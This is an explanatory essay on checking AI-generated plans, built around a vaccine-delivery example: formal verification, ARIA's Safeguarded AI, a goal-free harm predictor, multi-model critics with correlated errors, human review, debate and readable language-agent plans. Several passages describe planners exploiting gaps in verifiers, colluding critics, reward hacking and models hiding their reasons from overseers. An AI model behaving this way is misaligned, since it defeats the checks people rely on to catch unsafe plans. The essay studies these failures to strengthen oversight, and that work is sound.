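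P_m(harm | plan) ≤ δ,

where δ is the highest acceptable risk.

The vaccine spoils after 16 minutes with the truck's doors open, so a driver who always takes two minutes to unload a box can safely unload eight before shutting the doors. If the model instead allows anything from one and a half to three minutes per box, eight boxes could take 24 minutes, and the verifier rejects the plan. It accepts a plan to unload five at a time, which takes 15 minutes at most. This guarantee doesn't require predicting how fast a particular driver works, but it no longer applies if a driver stops to answer the phone and takes five minutes per box.

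Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. These are some of the levels:

| Component | Low level | Middle level | High level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully checked | 4: a model with a proof that it agrees with the laws of physics |
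| Specification (0 to 7) | 2: ordinary language that an opaque AI system interprets | 3: hand-written formal rules for a few properties | 7: everything people might want, in every situation |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 9: a proven limit on the probability of failure |

They think strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. The description that let the vaccine get warm would rate roughly 3 for its world model, 3 for its specification and 9 for its verifier, but a high verifier grade doesn't make up for a fact missing from the model.

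Doubt about the model carries over to the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan proved safe in the model is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Small doubts therefore add up over a long plan. The proof doesn't determine ε, which has to come from experience with the model.

Monitoring can limit the harm when the model turns out to be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest comparing what happens with what the model predicts and switching to a simple backup plan when they disagree. If a thermometer near the doors reads 7 degrees when the model predicts 5, the driver could shut the doors and call the depot, but this requires the agency to have put a thermometer there.

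### Is proof the only path?

Dalrymple sketched an earlier version of this plan in 2022 under the name "open agency architecture", a term that the researcher Eric Drexler uses for a separate proposal. People and AI systems would build a world model that human experts could understand, and AI systems would then search for a course of action that provably met a formal specification. The plan depended on the hypotheses that such a model could cover enough of the world to get humanity through the most dangerous period of AI development, and that people could write down conditions that rule out catastrophe without first defining everything they value.

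Dalrymple expected that if either hypothesis was false, the plan would fail visibly before anyone used the system. The vaccine example gives reason to doubt this, because nothing about the accepted plan showed that the door rule was missing.

In the discussion that followed, one critic pointed out that people are bad at judging formal statements even a few hundred lines long, and asked why the system shouldn't refer directly to human judgement. Dalrymple replied that human judgement is inconsistent, and that laws have reduced harm by clearly defining what is definitely bad. Another concern was that a system able to find the required plan could also find gaps in the theorem, much as a planner's search finds errors in its evaluator. Dalrymple hoped to address this by using a large set of models, so that at least one would predict the harm from any trick. He agreed that a small working example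 should be possible.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, went further and called proof "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI", meaning AI with general abilities at or above human level. They argue that a system can't prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible, however intelligent it is, and that people can easily check its proofs without trusting it. They want chips that won't run any program without a proof of safety, and laboratory machines that won't make DNA without one.

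That argument is sound for mathematics, but a proof about the physical world shows only that something is impossible according to a model. In 2024 Tegmark and Omohundro joined Dalrymple and others in a milder position. They still argued that tests alone are not enough, but they called for a range of methods and accepted that guarantees might also come from extracting understandable rules from a trained system and proving those rules safe.

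### People, cells and hardware

Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough model of the open world. Human behaviour is the most obvious difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that an accurate and understandable model of it would itself amount to an AI with general human-level abilities. They propose instead to allow for a range of behaviour and check the plan against all of it, as in the unloading example.

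This works only if the range is fairly narrow. If the model allows everything a driver might do, including selling the vaccine, no plan passes. Somebody has to decide which behaviour to leave out, and the proof can't test that decision.

Biology raises a different problem. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells. They propose to infer those facts from data and leave a wide margin for error. The guarantee then depends partly on whether new molecules resemble those in the data, so it has the same weakness as the statistical methods. It is much easier to prove that a DNA synthesis machine won't make the sequences of certain known pathogens than to prove that it won't make anything dangerous.

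Proofs about software also assume that the hardware works as its designers intended. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the chips. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the proofs to processors and sensors that erase their secret keys when they detect tampering. Each extension replaces one assumption with a more basic one about materials and manufacturing.

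Dalrymple and colleagues also argue, more generally, that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so a regulator can challenge them. They add that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough to check those plans.

The first reply is convincing, but it is a better argument for writing models down than for calling the result a guarantee. The second is weaker. Even if a system can predict the world, people may not be able to read or confirm its predictions. And an attacker needs to understand only one route to a disaster, while a defender's model has to cover all of them.

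Still, a model doesn't have to be complete to be useful. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a deeper theory of engineering helped bring the rate below 0.4 percent. Engineers managed this by adding margins for what they didn't know, rather than by modelling every atom. The comparison fails in one respect because, unlike a bridge, a planner under heavy optimisation effectively searches for errors in its engineer's model.

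### What happened to Safeguarded AI

Dalrymple went on to test these ideas in a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has £59 million. It began in 2024 and will end in late 2027. The original aim was to use advanced AI under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy and transport. This was meant to persuade governments and companies that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

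ARIA changed the plan twice. In November 2025, it dropped the part that would have trained specialised AI systems. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models were likely to gain the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later cancelled the second phase of its work on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, where it is funding eight projects with £22 million. Nora Ammann adds in the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. Ammann now directs the programme and Dalrymple advises it.

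One of the surviving projects addresses a problem similar to the vaccine delivery. Its team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of those chains, and is now developing products with industrial partners. Ammann also lists vaccine supply chains among the possible uses of the programme's tools, and describes planners whose recommendations would come with guarantees relative to a formal model.

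So far, the programme has produced tools and models for physical systems, but not evidence that a guaranteed plan works better in practice. ARIA attributed the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, not to a failure of the modelling. But the change moved the money to software, where a formal model can describe the system almost exactly.

### If proof becomes cheap

Software is also where proof has worked best so far. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro divided creating provably safe software into four steps: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. They called the last two "the two really hard steps". Proving the correctness of seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 years of work in total. seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on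 real machines, including a helicopter.

AI could greatly reduce the effort that proofs require. Ammann points out that this effort has grown steeply with the size of a system, and that AI tools could change this. The eight projects that ARIA is funding will test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware, including code on millions of Android devices.

Even if proofs were easy to produce, deciding what to prove would still be hard. Suppose an AI system proves that programs built from a software library can't crash with a memory error, as long as they do one thing at a time and the input stays below a set size. The proof would be valuable because attackers often exploit memory errors, but it wouldn't show that the library computes the right answers or that it is safe in programs that do several things at once.

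The agency could have a proof that its route planner never crashes and still spoil 24 boxes. An AI system might prove within minutes that a plan obeys the door rule, but only if somebody has thought of the rule. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier, trust will depend more and more on specifications and assumptions. The programme is funding tools that help people find mistakes in them, for example by showing unexpected cases that a specification allows.

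### A predictor without goals

A system that estimates harm directly might not need anyone to think of a rule against each harm. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world but have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would answer questions by weighing each theory's predictions. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

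One use would be to guard a planner that does have goals. Before each action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if the estimate was above a limit. If D is the data and T a theory, the estimate for action a is

P(harm | a, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(harm | a, T),

added up over all the theories. Suppose the planner proposes to unload 20 boxes on a hot day without shutting the doors.

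| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of spoiling vaccine if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The cooling unit copes with open doors | 70% | 1% |
| Boxes near the doors warm slowly | 25% | 10% |
| All the boxes warm quickly | 5% | 90% |

The estimate is 0.7 + 2.5 + 4.5 = 7.7 percent. With a limit of 5 percent, the system blocks the plan. A predictor that used only the most likely theory would have estimated 1 percent and allowed the plan. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues also analysed a stricter rule that judges an action by the most harmful theory that is still plausible. If a theory with a 5 percent probability counts as plausible, the estimate rises to 90 percent.

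The main attraction of the proposal is that a system that had learned enough about refrigeration could flag the problem without the agency having to write a rule about doors. Because the predictor has no goals, it also gains nothing if a plan goes ahead, which should remove one motive for misreporting.

In return, the agency gets an estimate instead of a proof. The mathematics works only if the system considers a theory close to the truth. If none of its theories involves the doors, the system will confidently approve the plan. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Bengio, note that calculating the exact probabilities of all the theories is usually impractical. A neural network can approximate them, and the approximation should improve with more computing power, but an untested network can be badly wrong about an unfamiliar action.

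A predictor's lack of goals doesn't guarantee honest answers either. If people train the predictor on their own judgements of harm, the theorems by Friedl and colleagues apply to it, and it may learn to predict what its trainers would think. A planner that keeps revising a blocked plan until it passes will also tend to find cases where the predictor underestimates the harm.

The limit also has to apply to the whole plan, because many small risks, each below the limit, can add up to a large one.

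Blocking a plan can do harm too. During an outbreak, a delivery with a 7.7 percent chance of spoiling the vaccine may be far better than no delivery. Ammann describes specifications that limit how much more risk a plan adds than doing nothing, which would suit this case better than a fixed limit. Even then, the predictor should send a blocked plan to the dispatcher instead of cancelling the delivery, since someone may be able to make the plan safe just by shutting the doors.

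## Dividing the work between separate models and human reviewers

Where no proof covers a plan, the health agency can still have other models and people look for its faults. Eric Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model*, proposes organising all large and risky AI tasks this way. For the vaccine delivery, the work might go as follows:

1. The dispatcher states the goal, and several models each propose a different plan.
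2. Other models criticise the plans and compare them.
3. The dispatcher reads the criticism and chooses a plan.
4. Separate systems carry out the plan in small tasks, each with its own deadline and budget. One books the truck, for example, and another tells the driver what to load.
5. Further models monitor the results, and the dispatcher changes the plan if necessary.

Drexler contrasts an open agency with a single agent that both makes and carries out its plans. Such an agent may keep its plans internal, where nobody can read them. In an open agency, the model that makes a plan has to output it, because other systems need it to do their work.

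Drexler later called such arrangements "role architectures". One capable model could do every job under different instructions, so the design costs little to set up, but it costs more to run. In the discussion of the proposal, one supporter estimated that it would need 10 to 20 times as much hardware as a single agent, and a critic doubted that it would be fast or cheap enough to compete. Speed matters little when planning a delivery that takes 48 hours, but it would matter when steering the truck.

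### Can unreliable parts make a reliable whole?

Suppose one plan in ten has a serious flaw. Each of two critics misses one flaw in ten, and the dispatcher misses half. If they all miss flaws independently, only one plan in 2,000 goes ahead with a serious flaw, although no part of the system is nearly that reliable. The argument depends on four premises:

- The proposals differ enough that at least one of them is good.
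- The critics miss different flaws.
- The people who choose can tell a good plan from a bad one.
- The models don't help each other get bad plans approved.

Small tasks provide some protection even if these assumptions fail. If the agency sends eight boxes to clinic A and checks their temperature before loading the rest, a flaw that everyone missed can spoil eight boxes instead of 40.

Models can help each other without conspiring. If developers reward both the planner and the critic whenever the dispatcher approves a plan, both do better when the critic stays silent. A participant in the discussion of Drexler's proposal argued that competition would prevent this, because people would stop using a model once they caught it deceiving them. Competition can only have this effect if someone detects the deception. Another participant worried that a system of well-behaved models could still go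 wrong as a whole, for example if every part of it gains from a larger budget. The agency could reduce the problem by rewarding critics only for objections that turn out to be right.

How much a second critic adds depends on whether it misses the same flaws as the first. If two critics each miss 10 percent of flaws independently, both miss 1 percent. Now suppose that they share blind spots. In half of all flaws, they always reach the same verdict, and in the other half they judge independently. Each critic still misses 10 percent of the flaws in each half, so half of its misses come from the shared blind spots. The share of flaws that both miss is then

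0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × (10% × 10%) = 5.5%.

More critics hardly help, because they all miss the same 5 percent:

| Critics | Flaws that all of them miss, if independent | Flaws that all of them miss, with shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.05% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5% |

Like any evaluator, the critics have more chances to err when they compare more plans. If they judge 20 flawed plans, the chance that at least one passes both is 18 percent when the critics err independently and 68 percent when they tend to miss the same flaws.

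Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general formula. If two critics have error rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, they both err with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With error rates of 10 percent and a correlation of 0.5, this also gives 5.5 percent. Halving the correlation lowers the result to 3.25 percent, and halving both error rates lowers it to 2.6 percent. The agency may therefore gain more from more accurate critics than from less correlated ones.

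### How often models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies are much less independent than they look, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models become more similar as they become more capable. Better models will therefore miss fewer flaws, but a larger share of the flaws they miss may be missed by all of them.

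*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At least one model chose the right answer for 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If the planner underestimates the risk of a flood, a second model probably will too.

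One way to express the overlap is to ask how many independent judges a panel is worth. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges would almost never have been wrong together. Some of these sentences are ambiguous even to people, so the panel might do better on plain matters of fact.

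Language models can fail together even on mathematics problems, which have definite answers. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 such problems to 67 models, and every model failed on the same 17. That is about 2.5 times as many as the correlations between the models would predict, though the ratio is uncertain with only 17 cases. Voting could not have produced the right answer to those problems, because no model had given it.

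Shared conventions explain some of these failures. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six science problems on which a whole panel of models agreed on the wrong answer, and counted four as genuine errors. In each of those four, the models applied the same convention or rule of thumb where it didn't fit, such as reporting the heat of a chemical reaction per mole. Similarly, a panel of critics could approve the plan that spoils 24 boxes if they had all learned that vaccine is safe as long as the cooling unit is on.

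Using critics from different companies seems to reduce shared errors only slightly. When Gorbett and colleagues paired models from the same family, the correlation between their errors was 0.36, and both accepted the same false claim 9.8 percent of the time. For models from different families, the correlation was 0.26 and the rate was 8.9 percent. With a different method of reading the models' verdicts from their internal states, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

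*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found a larger benefit in a small study of a task closer to criticising plans. Song planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 percent and missed 65 errors. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer.

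The agency can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers by asking both critics about a claim and its opposite, as Gorbett and colleagues suggest. For example, it could ask each critic whether the truck reaches the bridge before closing time, and separately whether the truck arrives too late. If both critics answer yes to both questions, they share an error. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, up to 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check alone could prove that at least 11 percent were false. But if both critics have the wrong closing time, they can answer consistently and still be wrong.

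A critic that works differently should help more. A validator, like those in the LLM-Modulo framework, doesn't share a language model's tendencies. People's mistakes also differ more from a model's than another model's do. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.60 between two models' errors and 0.41 between people's and a model's. If the dispatcher can judge the plans, they may therefore add more than another model would.

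### Do people prefer the plans that help them?

Many developers train models on people's preferences, which assumes that people can recognise a helpful plan. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, tested this with an interface called Planorama, where 126 people answered 300 maths and trivia questions with the help of plans from language models. For each question, participants picked which of two plans they thought would help them more. They then received one of the two at random and followed it step by step, using a calculator or web search.

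This produced 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to carry out a plan. The researchers counted a plan as more helpful if people answered faster and more accurately with it, after adjusting for each person's skill. The table shows how often different methods picked the more helpful plan. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Method | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of users | 52% | 56% |
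| GPT-4o, asked which plan would help | 59% | 56% |
| Six reward models | 51–60% | 51–53% |
| GPT-4o agent, after trying both plans | 57% | 63% |

People's preferences predicted the more helpful plan barely better than guessing. Participants did about as well with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had picked, so individual tastes don't explain the poor predictions.

People tended to prefer short plans and familiar methods. For a question about how many three-point shots a basketball player made per game, most people preferred a plan that first totalled her points over all 15 games, but only 30 percent got the right answer with it on their first try. Everyone got the right answer on their first try with the other plan, which worked out her points for a single game. Other flaws appeared only when someone tried the plan. One trivia plan looked fine but relied on a single web search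 that led to an irrelevant page.

These results are weaker evidence about whether people notice dangerous plans. Both plans for a question were usually workable, and most of the failures the researchers examined happened when someone carried out a correct step badly. In tests by Shi and colleagues, groups of three people without AI help correctly judged 89.7 percent of detailed, unsafe plans. A dispatcher who is poor at choosing between two reasonable routes may still be good at rejecting a plan that would plainly spoil the vaccine.

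The agency should therefore judge routes by how past deliveries went, and use its staff's preferences only where it has no such record. Before a new route goes ahead, the dispatcher could talk through each step with a driver, which would be more likely than a quick reading to reveal steps that are hard to carry out.

### When does a critic help its reader?

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides who is right. Researchers hope that judges can recognise the better argument even if they couldn't find the answer alone. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this in experiments with 507 people, on scientific and technical topics that few of them knew well. Each person chose between two statements, and the researchers balanced the groups so that about half began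 with a mistaken view.

Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, but they still chose the wrong statement more than 40 percent of the time. Accuracy didn't improve when a single model argued for one answer and the person could ask it questions. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3 percent. Discussing the debate as a group added nothing. The agency might therefore do best to have several staff members read the arguments separately and then vote.

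Weaker AI judges had mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, though this may be due to chance. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They had one model solve a programming or logic problem, another criticise the solution, and a weaker one decide whether it was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of five combinations of models, where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critique. A single critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

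Debate can also reduce reward hacking during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model trained on another model's verdicts eventually learned to exploit them, and its accuracy collapsed. Training through debate prevented the collapse. The tests used questions with known answers, so it is unclear whether debate would work for plans whose quality nobody can check.

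Help from a model can also make people worse at catching its mistakes. Shi and colleagues collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 tasks, such as spotting deception or unsafe actions. Without help, people correctly answered 36.7 percent of the tasks that a Claude Sonnet model got wrong. When they saw that model's three best answers, with reasons, before giving their own, they correctly answered 20.6 percent. On detailed unsafe plans, accuracy fell from 89.7 to 81.2 percent with this help, and to 84.9 percent when a Gemini model instead divided the task into parts and filled in most of them. The study doesn't prove that the help caused these drops, but they are consistent with people adopting the models' mistakes.

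How well people review a model's work seems to depend on what it shows them. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked 1,918 factual sentences with the help of a Google DeepMind model. They relied on the model too much when it showed its verdict, confidence and explanation, and did better when it showed only search results and quotations. The best arrangement used the model's verdict when it was confident and gave the remaining sentences to people with this evidence. It was right 91.3 percent of the time, compared with 87.7 percent for the model alone. But the evidence stopped helping as people gained practice, so the agency would need to keep testing whatever arrangement it chose.

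For the health agency, the safest critic would quote the bridge operator's new timetable and name the step in the plan that conflicts with it. The dispatcher can check that in a minute. A critic that only reports that the plan is safe gives the dispatcher a reason to stop looking for problems without providing anything to check.

### Do written plans control what an agent does?

All of this review depends on people being able to read the plans. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that readable plans make "language agents" easier to oversee than other AI agents. A language agent consists of a language model and files that hold its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. At each step, the model reads the relevant sentences and writes what to do next. In one experiment with such agents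 in a simulated town, one agent decided to run in a local election and spent the day asking the others for their votes.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this design avoids two common problems. Developers of older agents had to express a goal as a numerical reward, which often went wrong. For example, researchers who wanted an agent to stack a red block on a blue one rewarded it for raising the bottom of the red block, so it turned the block over instead. A language agent can read the instruction to stack the blocks. It can also distinguish means from ends, so if told to open chests, it won't go on collecting keys when there are no chests left.

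The third advantage is oversight, since a person or a less capable AI system could read an agent's plan to seize power and stop the agent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from an earlier estimate of a 10 percent chance that people lose control of human-level AI with catastrophic results. They calculate that language agents could lower that chance to 1.9 percent, or to 0.05 percent on more optimistic assumptions. These figures are illustrative and depend heavily on how well the written plans reflect what the agent will do.

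The main objection is that the sentences may not control the agent's behaviour. The language model inside it might have goals of its own, or write a plan for reasons it doesn't state. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that the model doesn't know that its answers control an agent, so it has no reason to mislead. They add that it would have to store any long-term scheme in the agent's files, where people could find it.

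That reply is weaker now, because developers train models to work as agents and tell them which tools they control. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini couldn't get GPT-4 to reproduce the problem of misleading reasons, so they also doubted that newer models would have it. But Anthropic later found that reasoning models often didn't mention a hint that had changed their answer. An instruction in English doesn't fully avoid the problem of faulty rewards, because developers use rewards to train the model that interprets the instruction.

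As an extra safeguard, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest running ten copies of the model and acting only if all ten recommend the same plan. This would catch random errors, but not a blind spot that all ten share.

Drexler's separation of roles addresses part of the objection better. A model that carries out its own plan can depart from the text, but if an ordinary program carries out the 84 actions exactly as written, the text controls what happens, whatever the model's reasons for writing it. The steps have to be precise, though, because a step like "Arrange transport to clinic C" leaves the important choices to whoever carries it out.

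This makes the plan a reliable record of what the system will do, but the dispatcher still has to judge whether the system should do it. For example, the plan that spoils 24 boxes of vaccine is clear, and the system carries out every action in it as written.
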